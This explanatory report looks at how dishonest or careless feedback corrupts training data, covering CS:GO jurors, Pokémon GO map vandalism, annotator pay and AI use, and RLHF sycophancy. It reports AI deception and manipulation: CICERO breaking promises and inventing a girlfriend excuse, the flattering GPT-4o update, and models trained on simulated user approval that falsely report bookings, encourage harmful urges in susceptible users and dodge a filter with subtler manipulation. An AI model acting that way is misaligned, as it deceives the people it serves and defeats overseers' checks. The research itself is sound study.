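A teenager known as 2Eggs trained a model, HestiaNet, on earlier successful reports and used it in place of a human juror to review Overwatch cases. Over two years, 14,515 of the 14,782 cases it reviewed ended in a ban, or 98.19%. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI* doubted what this showed. The figure seems to imply that HestiaNet voted to convict in every case, and it doesn't count cheaters the program missed. If nearly all the players reviewed were guilty, a program that always voted "guilty" would have scored about as well.

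2Eggs said he wanted to rid the game of cheaters, and there is no sign that he voted falsely for gain. But his verdicts were still low-effort answers, because no person had watched the replays. If Valve used any of them for training, VACnet would have learned from the output of another model, itself trained on past verdicts, that was labelled as human judgement. Valve could check whether jurors and VACnet were making the same mistakes by comparing convictions with detections from VAC, its older anti-cheat software. VAC doesn't depend on jurors, because it looks for cheating programs running alongside the game, but it misses some cheats, so the comparison would be incomplete.

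### Fake parks on a public map

Pokémon GO players have added false data to OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers draw, anyone can edit, and many companies rely on. The problem was bad source data, which the game read directly from the map. There is no documented case of a model being trained on the fakes.

In Pokémon GO, players walk around the real world to find and catch virtual creatures. Its developer, Niantic, used OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, to help decide what would appear where. According to OpenStreetMap, the data behind the game's "nests", places where one kind of creature gathers, dates from around the end of 2016, and the same update set the areas where nothing could appear. In November 2017, players worked out that parks on the map determined where certain special battles could take place. Players could therefore hope to improve the game at home by drawing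 a park around their house on the map.

Many players improved the map by adding real roads and buildings, and the game brought it new editors. Others added parks that did not exist or deleted schools. After the game introduced creatures that live on beaches, fake beaches appeared on the map in back gardens and on golf courses. The forum thread *Beware of fake beaches (Pokémon Go)* describes someone who added fake schools, apparently believing that schools kept creatures away and that this would spoil the game for rivals. The same person eagerly removed other players' fake parks, which made the map more accurate, so anyone judging them by their share of good edits might have trusted them.

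*Cartographic Vandalism in the Era of Location-Based Games* (Juhász, Novack and colleagues, 2020) found that the vandalism was sporadic and short-lived. Volunteers discovered most of the harmful edits quickly and got faster over time, and a small, dedicated group kept up the repairs. A conference talk, *Exploring the Effects of Pokémon Go Vandalism on OpenStreetMap* (Juhász, Hochmair and colleagues, 2019), described the method and gave early figures. The researchers searched the comments that volunteers attach to their edits for "Pokémon" together with words such as "revert" or "remove", then traced each repair back to the edit it had undone.

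| | Vandals | Fixers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 676 | 148 |
| Median age of account | 35 minutes | 4.8 years |

Volunteers fixed two thirds of the harmful edits within a day. The median time was 8.5 hours, but the mean was about 19 days, and one edit lasted around two years. The median indicates how soon someone will notice a typical fake, but the number of fakes in a copy of the whole map depends on the mean. If players add one fake a day and each lasts 19 days on average, about 19 are on the map at any moment, even though half disappear within 8.5 hours. Niantic worked from such copies. The map it introduced in November 2017 seems to have used data from August, so a fake from August could appear in the game long after a volunteer had removed it.

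The method is also biased towards a reassuring result, because it could find only edits that somebody had noticed, repaired and described as related to Pokémon. It might miss a convincing fake park in a quiet suburb. Juhász and colleagues thought it unlikely that volunteers would catch every harmful edit.

Besides deleting material, the volunteers commented on 45% of the harmful sets of edits, and 46 of the 166 vandals they contacted replied. The researchers concluded that talking to people helped turn some potential vandals into useful mappers. They also quote a statement that Niantic was changing its rules so that areas with good edits would get more creatures and areas where players tried to game the system would get fewer. That would remove the motive, but it would also affect honest players who lived near a cheat. New accounts are a useful warning sign, since half the vandals' accounts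 were no more than about 35 minutes old, but many honest newcomers also start with an edit near home.

### Learning to negotiate from people who may be lying

Diplomacy differs from the other three because its rules allow lying. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Winning is hard without allies, but promises are not binding. A player who promises a neighbour peace and then attacks an undefended border may gain a great deal.

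Meta trained an AI system called CICERO on 40,408 online games of Diplomacy containing 12.9 million messages, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They wanted a separate planning program to control the language model's messages, so they had to label every training message with the moves it was about. The obvious labels were the moves that players actually made, but a player might write "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attack Belgium. A model trained on that pair would learn to send friendly messages when planning an attack.

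The researchers dealt with this in four steps:

1. They gave every turn a "lie score". An early dialogue model estimated how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".
2. They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained a second model, the intent model, to predict players' moves from what they had said.
3. The intent model labelled each message with the moves that an honest sender would probably have made.
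4. They trained CICERO's dialogue model to write the players' messages when given those labels.

The removal in step 2 affected only the intent model. The dialogue model still learned from the liars' messages, but with new labels. The promise from the player who offered support and then attacked became an example of how someone who intends to give support would phrase the offer. On a small test set, 97% of the labels matched what the messages said, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The test did not measure how well the lie score identified liars. The researchers chose the 5% figure, and no one knows how many turns contained lies.

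During play, the planning program chose CICERO's moves and the dialogue model wrote messages to fit them. Other programs then discarded messages that seemed inconsistent with the plan or would worsen CICERO's prospects, for example by revealing an attack to its victim. In 40 online games, CICERO scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they achieved this by making its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

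In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed that description after reading the published games. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to support England against anyone who invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed it. In another game, CICERO attacked Russia, a human player it had a non-aggression agreement with. Asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. After a ten-minute technical failure, it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

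These examples exposed different gaps in the method. CICERO recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a promise could match the plan when CICERO sent it but not an hour later. Cleaning the training data couldn't prevent this, because the false promise arose from a change of plan during play. The girlfriend excuse probably has a different cause. The labels covered only moves on the board, so they gave no control over small talk, and human players type this kind of excuse.

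The North Sea case is the hardest to reconcile with Meta's claim. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain it, since the promise to England came after the agreement with Germany. They define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition can apply to CICERO even though its planning considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and had no component for building up a deception over several turns. The case counts as deception if it belongs to a pattern, but a few transcripts can't show how common the pattern was.

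Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure deception in the game Diplomacy. They ran 24 games in which two to four paid human players faced several copies of CICERO and knew that an AI was taking part. The human players marked each message they received as true or false and each one they sent as honest or not. A program also compared promises about particular moves with the moves players then made.

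| Sender and receiver | Messages the receiver thought were lies | Messages with a broken promise, according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 14.4% | 0.76% |
| Human to human | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to CICERO | not applicable | 1.2% |

People suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, yet the program flagged CICERO for broken promises about half as often as it flagged people. The suspicions are poor evidence, since players correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages from other humans. The program was not very accurate either. Only 51% of the broken promises it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. If it made these errors equally often for both groups, the true rates would be about 0.5% for CICERO and 1.1% for people, so CICERO would still have broken promises about half as often. But the program could not detect false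 offers of alliance, because they name no particular move, and the betrayals that Park and colleagues describe partly involve such offers.

Meta's filtering may well have made CICERO more honest than the people it learned from, at least about specific moves. We can't be sure that the filtering was the cause, because nobody ran the same test on a version trained without it. Park and colleagues are right that "largely honest" left out some serious exceptions. Their claim that deception helped CICERO win the North Sea game by a wide margin is less certain. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of CICERO play one another, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 territories, an estimate compatible with no gain, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. However, human opponents may be easier to mislead than copies of CICERO.

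In the same experiment, players admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to CICERO and 2% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected CICERO not to hold a grudge. A model trained on games like these would learn from people who lied more than usual because their opponent was a machine.

### Where the truth can be checked

None of the four games based rewards directly on whether an answer was true. Jurors earned points for agreeing, mappers got creatures wherever the map showed a park, and negotiators gained from being believed. Operators also had to rely on figures that could look good even when the data were bad: agreement with the majority, a high conviction rate, and a short median repair time.

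They differ in what an operator can compare the answers with.

| Case | What a false answer can earn | Evidence that does not rest on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | Currency, later a higher rank | Staff verdicts, which are also opinions |
| Overwatch and VACnet | Revenge for a loser; continued play for a cheater | Software that detects some cheating programs |
| OpenStreetMap | More or rarer creatures nearby | Aerial photographs or a visit |
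| CICERO | A better position in the game | The moves each player submitted |

A fake park is the easiest false answer to deal with, because one volunteer with a photograph can overrule any number of players. Broken promises in Diplomacy also leave a record, so Meta could relabel its data without asking players whether they had meant what they wrote. However, the record looks the same whether a player lied or honestly changed plans.

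The Tribunal had nothing comparable, because "toxic" has no definition beyond people's judgement. Statistical methods for spotting unreliable jurors would have had to start from the votes, and a juror who always voted "punish" would have agreed with 84% of verdicts. Riot could have rewarded jurors less for matching a common verdict. It could also have mixed in players whom nobody had reported. Votes to punish them would have exposed jurors who weren't reading the cases, and the model trained on the votes would have had examples of ordinary behaviour.

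## Does paying people more buy more reliable data?

People who label data for a living benefit from finishing sooner, though they rarely gain anything from a false answer itself. Better pay can encourage careful work, but only if care improves the answer and the buyer can see the difference. Many annotation tasks don't meet both conditions, and since ChatGPT appeared, annotators can easily produce acceptable answers without doing the task.

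### What pay per task rewards

On Mechanical Turk, the person who posts a task reviews the finished work and accepts or rejects it. A rejected worker loses the fee and part of their approval rating, which serves as their reputation on the site. Workers therefore have an incentive to do many tasks quickly while making each one look acceptable. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that this encourages efficiency but risks rushed work. An hourly wage removes the incentive to rush, but it pays labelers the same amount however much effort they make.

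Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, wrote the worker's choice as a formula. Work of quality q is worth this much to the person doing it:

U(q) = p × P(accepted) + b × P(bonus) − c(q)

Here p is the basic pay, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's guesses about what work of quality q will earn.

Suppose a task pays 50 cents with no bonus. A worker thinks her work has a 70% chance of acceptance if she skims and a 95% chance if she is careful. She values the effort of skimming at 10 cents and the effort of careful work at 30 cents. Skimming is then worth 25 cents to her and careful work 17.5 cents, so she skims. If the task pays $1.50, skimming is worth 95 cents and careful work about $1.13, so she works carefully. But if the buyer can't tell careful work from skimming, both have the same chance of acceptance,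 and skimming is the better choice whatever the task pays.

An experiment by Ho and colleagues supports the idea that fear of rejection keeps people working. They asked 1,000 workers to find 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article, and guaranteed some of the workers payment for finding just one. When no bonus was offered, workers with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than those who had to guess what the buyer would accept.

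### Where more money helped

Experiments on pay have produced different results for different kinds of work. The table covers Ho and colleagues' four tasks, a 2009 study by Mason and Watts, and *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023).

| Task | Study | What more money changed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Ho and colleagues | About 1.3 more mistakes found |
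| Spotting differences between pictures | Ho and colleagues | More correct answers |
| Transcribing handwriting | Ho and colleagues | Little or nothing |
| Transcribing accented speech | Ho and colleagues | Nothing |
| Sorting photographs by time, solving word puzzles | Mason and Watts | More tasks completed, but no better |
| Judging wheelchair access from photographs | Laux and colleagues | Accuracy up by about two percentage points |

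Ho and colleagues explain their mixed results by whether extra effort improves the work. In the spelling task, each extra minute a worker spent was associated with finding 0.42 more mistakes. With the speech recordings, extra time made no difference. Workers without a bonus got only 75% of the words right, so there was room to improve, but a bonus doesn't help someone who can't understand the accent. With handwriting, workers without a bonus were already 95% accurate, which left little room to improve. Ho and colleagues suggest that buyers run a small trial to compare time spent with quality before they offer bonuses.

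A five-cent bonus on top of the 50-cent base pay had little or no effect on proofreading, but a one-dollar bonus improved it. Giving the dollar to everyone worked about as well as giving it only to people who found 75% of the mistakes that others had found, but it cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents.

That bonus rewarded agreement with other workers, as the Tribunal in League of Legends did. This is fairly safe when workers are looking for spelling mistakes, because the easiest way to match other careful readers is to find the mistakes. But if workers were comparing responses by preference, the same bonus would pay them to guess what the majority likes.

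Mason and Watts suggested that workers take whatever the buyer offers as the fair price, so those who are paid more don't feel they owe better work. Ho and colleagues suggested instead that the additional instructions Mason and Watts gave their workers may have shown them how good the work had to be, so they had no reason to exceed that standard for higher pay. Both explanations fit the result, and the studies used different tasks, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

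Laux and colleagues compared the effects of extra pay and clearer instructions. They asked 307 people on Prolific, a platform used mainly by researchers, to judge whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. Some had only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help, while others had detailed rules about steps, doorsteps and ramps. Half of all participants could earn £3 on top of £4.50 if they got at least eight of ten randomly chosen images right.

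The detailed rules raised accuracy from 74.9% to 85.6%. The bonus raised it only from 78.2% to 80.1%, although people who could earn it spent 27% longer on each image. Among people with the same instructions, the bonus made a statistically significant difference only for those with the detailed rules. The bonus seems to have made people try harder, but the extra effort helped little when they didn't know what the buyer wanted.

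The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because one of the researchers had used them to label the images. Under the rules, for example, a ramp must have a handrail, so someone with only the general standard could make a sensible judgement about a ramp without one and still lose a point. Even so, a buyer who wants consistent labels would gain from the rules.

### Can payment weaken the wish to do well?

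In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Santy and colleagues argue that relying on money can make data worse. In their account, payment gradually replaces whatever interest people had in the task. Platforms respond with more rewards and tighter control, which leads contributors to look for shortcuts, such as using AI models.

In a 1973 experiment, Lepper and colleagues studied preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. One group drew for a promised reward, a second received an unexpected reward, and a third got nothing. Once the rewards had stopped, the children who had been promised one spent significantly less of their free time drawing than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward were also rated slightly lower. One explanation is that people infer their motives from what they do, so a child who draws for a prize concludes that the prize was the reason.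 Another is that a reward makes a free choice feel like an obligation.

The experiment applies best to how people who already like an activity behave after they have been paid for it and the payment ends. Most annotators started because of the pay, and they are still being paid. According to Laux and colleagues, several research reviews have found that financial incentives improve performance on uninteresting work, and the reviews differ only on interesting work. Laux and colleagues considered labelling entrances uninteresting, and proofreading for planted mistakes probably is too. Payment is therefore more likely to do harm on a site like Wikipedia, where people already care about the result, than on routine labelling.

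But Santy and colleagues also make a claim about the long run, which the pay experiments can't refute. Ho and colleagues' picture task took about nine minutes on average, too short to show whether payment wears down people's interest over months. Testing that would require following annotators on different pay schemes for much longer.

Santy and colleagues still recommend small incentives as a nudge, along with activities that people enjoy anyway, such as games. But small incentives can also make performance worse. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered questions from intelligence tests. A large enough bonus improved their scores, but students who got a very small one did worse than students who got none.

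### Annotators who hand the work to an AI model

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023) that workers on Mechanical Turk had used AI for 33 to 46% of the summaries they submitted. The researchers paid a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract. They trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's style, using summaries that people had written for an earlier study and 320 that ChatGPT had produced from the same instructions. The program classed 21 of the workers' 46 summaries as AI-written at a 50% confidence threshold, and 15 at a 98% threshold.

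The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the program correctly classed all five as human. With only 46 summaries, however, the range of statistical uncertainty is 20 to 61%.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific that July and again found that about a third of the summaries were AI-written. In a follow-up with 720 workers, the estimated share of AI-written summaries fell from 28% to 16% when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image so they could not copy it. Only 11 of the 31 workers who left clear traces of AI use admitted it.

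By 2025, Prolific and Mechanical Turk differed widely in how many participants appeared to use AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on both platforms, for the same $1.25. They flagged participants who admitted to using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure may include people who clicked "yes" without reading the question, and these were survey answers rather than training labels. Even so, a tenfold difference at the same pay means that the choice of platform can matter far more than the fee.

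When Xu and Malkin asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had used it. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead, but at least 27.5% of people there probably still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

Choosing people carefully can also be cheaper than it looks. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers because of inattention and poor quality. This raised the cost of crowd work from $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable ones. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate.

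Many researchers now know about the problem but lack a good remedy. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

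Commercial training data has the same problem. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that employers had dismissed several people working on OpenAI projects for using AI to do the work. The September 2026 investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with contractors. The projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time", and that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught.

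Another contractor admitted to using AI and showed Cox a purported termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. "I just needed a little boost," the contractor said. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which supplies people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026), which quotes from the investigation.

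The internal documents also bar reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work, from using GPTZero or any other AI detector, which the documents call unreliable. When Veselovsky and colleagues tried GPTZero in 2023, it recognised six of ten ChatGPT summaries. Reviewers also may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue.

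Some of those clues are weak. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Two human readers also judged the answers, and a fifth of the people they suspected showed no other sign of AI use. A reviewer who relies on style will probably accuse some honest people. According to the documents, reviewers should not explain their suspicions, because doing so would help cheats hide, but withholding the explanation also makes it harder for an honest contractor to reply.

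The 404 Media investigation shows that the practice exists and that employers punish it, but it can't show how common the practice is. The contractors were anonymous, and nobody has published a count of dismissals.

Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a raise may not solve the problem. Suppose that in the earlier example, using an AI model takes five cents' worth of effort and gives a 93% chance of acceptance, compared with 30 cents' worth and 95% for careful work. Careful work is then the better choice only if the task pays more than $12.50. If reviewers caught enough AI use to cut its chance of acceptance to 60%, a fee of 81 cents would be enough to make careful work better than either skimming or using AI.

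### What a model learns from hidden AI answers

An AI-written answer can be better than a tired worker's. In Veselovsky and colleagues' Prolific study, the summaries that seemed AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for human ones, but the AI summaries were also much more alike. AI use does more harm when a developer wants to know what people think. Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle personal data, and 29.6% of people who seemed to be answering for themselves wanted it deleted, compared with 11.1% of suspected AI users.

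The most serious risk is what researchers call model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output can lose the rarer parts of human language and get worse over repeated rounds. The damage depends on the kind and amount of AI text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on a mix of ordinary and AI-rephrased text did not necessarily harm a model, but models trained on mixes containing AI-written textbooks did worse on some other kinds of text. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models stayed within 3% of their normal performance when up to 20% of the data was AI-made.

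For some tasks the share can be much higher. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced human examples with AI-made ones in eight datasets for fact-checking and question answering. On almost all of them, replacing 90% of the examples did little harm, but replacing the last 10% caused a large drop in performance. Adding 125 human examples to a set of 5,000 reliably helped. On one dataset, it took more than 17,000 AI-made examples to match the benefit of 200 human ones, so a buyer could have paid about 85 times as much per human example and got the same benefit for the same total cost. On another, it typically took only 237. These results come from 2024 models, and newer ones may write better examples.

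Preference comparisons are closer to what the dismissed contractors were producing. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three models on human or AI-made comparisons, with the same budget for each kind. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30 and an AI-made one for general helpfulness about one cent, so $100 bought 76 human comparisons or nearly 10,000 AI-made ones.

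At equal cost, human data never outperformed AI-made data. With $13,000 worth of human comparisons, two of the three models beat the best result from AI-made data on helpfulness, but none did on summarising. The AI model that judged the results could have favoured AI-made data, although it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. Win rates also measure average preferences, so they could fail to show that less common preferences had been lost.

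A developer still loses out when contractors secretly use AI. Someone who pays $1.30 for a human judgement and gets a chatbot's is paying about 130 times too much. The developer also doesn't know which chatbot it was. A contractor in a hurry probably asks the chatbot only once, whereas Banerjee and colleagues asked their AI judge for 32 verdicts on each pair, shuffled the order of the answers and took the majority.

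Banning AI completely can also make labels less reliable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of labelling preferences by how often the labels agreed with a reference. People with AI help scored 87% and 77% on two measures, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone and 75% and 63% for AI alone. Most of the benefit came on objective tasks, where AI tools could check facts. A developer could openly allow AI help and record its use, so that the labels aren't mistaken for unaided human judgement.

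### Grievance and sabotage

Bad working conditions could lead to careless answers even when the pay is reasonable. Santy and colleagues argue that splitting work into tiny, repetitive tasks makes people lose sight of its purpose and stop caring. The contractor who lost their job for using AI told Cox that they "felt no joy in the work". In a survey that Laux and colleagues cite, people who label medical images said unclear instructions were the main cause of problems in their daily work. Laux and colleagues' own experiment is the best evidence that clearer instructions make labels more accurate.

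They also cite a 2023 report that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Such work could cause resentment, but poor conditions alone don't show that the workers' labels were bad.

Some direct evidence of sabotage comes from a fourth contractor Cox spoke to, who had trained models for various AI companies and wanted to harm that training. This person said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too, but said, "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse." Of the two habits, only picking the worst answer would push a reward model towards worse answers.

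Unpaid contributors have done similar things. Santy and colleagues describe how users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, altered or deleted their own posts to hinder AI training. They were angry that other people were profiting from their answers. They also objected to their work being used for a purpose they had not chosen, and more money would not necessarily settle that objection.

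Nobody has measured how common sabotage is among paid raters, or whether better pay reduces it. A well-paid rater has more to lose from dismissal, which should discourage sabotage if reviewers can detect it. But the reviewers in Cox's report were looking for signs of AI use, and a rater who reads both answers and deliberately picks the worse one shows none of them.

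## Can sincere feedback teach a model the wrong behaviour?

A user who asks a chatbot whether last night's rice is safe to eat will usually rate the reply before eating the rice. They may sincerely give a warm, confident answer a thumbs-up because it seems good at the time, then regret the rating if the rice makes them ill. What people approve of when they rate an answer can differ from what serves them later, and training a model to win approval can make that difference much larger.

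### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on human preferences can increase it. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(s × score) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here s is the strength of the optimisation, which is high when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak. If every answer that endorses the user's mistake scores g points more than every answer that corrects it, then:

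new odds of endorsing = old odds × e^(s × g)

Suppose the starting model endorses a mistake 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and raters choose the endorsing answer over the correcting one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference means a score gap of about 0.405. Training multiplies the odds of endorsing the mistake by e^(0.405s), or about 1.5^s, where s is how strongly training pushes the model towards higher-scoring answers. The trained model would endorse the mistake 27% of the time if s is 1, 65% if s is 5 and 94% if s is 10. Endorsing the mistake adds a little to the score every time, and training favours whatever scores highest, so the model doesn't simply reproduce the raters' 60–40 split.

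If raters had instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, then by the same arithmetic, training with s at 10 would have cut the rate from 20% to 0.4%. The outcome therefore depends on which answer the reward model scores higher for each question.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour answers that endorse a user's error. They took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher and fell on the rest. Stronger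 optimisation therefore reduced sycophancy on most prompts, but a model that had gone through RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than it had been before.

Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. For the second reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Paid raters often judge answers to other people's questions, whereas users who press thumbs-up judge answers to their own.

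### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed how the model used memories of past conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

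A small change in how the signals are weighted can have this effect. In a hypothetical case, the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one three points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.2 points. If the split is 70% to 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

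OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem for different reasons:

- Its standard test sets looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- Its safety tests mostly concerned harm done by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem.

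OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this decision "the wrong call". On the night of Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Their New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI itself has said only that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was one of several changes that may have contributed. It did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without each change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from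 the votes.

The investigation also found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had discussed the sycophancy in a dedicated Slack channel before the release. OpenAI described the late-March version it restored on Monday as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March version, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI had kept the March version for its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

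In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is hard to judge from return visits, because people can return to a chatbot that flatters them just as they return to one that helps. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily to the version that OpenAI had to withdraw, so this longer-term measure favoured the same model as the thumbs-up ratings.

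OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a release. It said it would block releases on testers' judgement even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to publish each update's known limitations. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside psychiatrists found it better at recognising mental health problems, but some users complained that it was cold. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

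### Learning which users to mislead

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had trained small models on nothing but simulated users' approval. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already received safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model talked with thousands of simulated users, each with a different opening situation.
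2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model on those votes with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it |
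| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

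In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore mixed in users who gave high ratings only to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and treat the others properly. Dishonest raters in the rice example needed nearly 29% of the votes to overturn a majority, but this 2% did not have to outvote anyone because the model could answer them differently. Encouraging every user would have lowered its score with the other 98%, so the model earned the highest total score by telling the two groups apart.

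The model did this using notes about each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another run, half the users were susceptible and the notes distinguished them from the rest only by favourite colour, red or blue. The model learned this pattern even faster. When both groups began with identical messages, it had to work out the difference during the conversation and often got it wrong, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the rest.

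Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but not always. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, yet the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through. Presumably the more encouraging of these earned higher ratings, so each round of training made the model a little more encouraging.

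In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, because it had access to the booking failure and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. The model instead learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by mentioning the weather, so that the user would give up on the ticket. The filter rarely flagged this as manipulation, and a user would also find it harder to detect than a ticket that doesn't exist.

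Adding ordinary safety examples also worked poorly, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It improved the models' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model, because nothing in the tests identified the user as susceptible.

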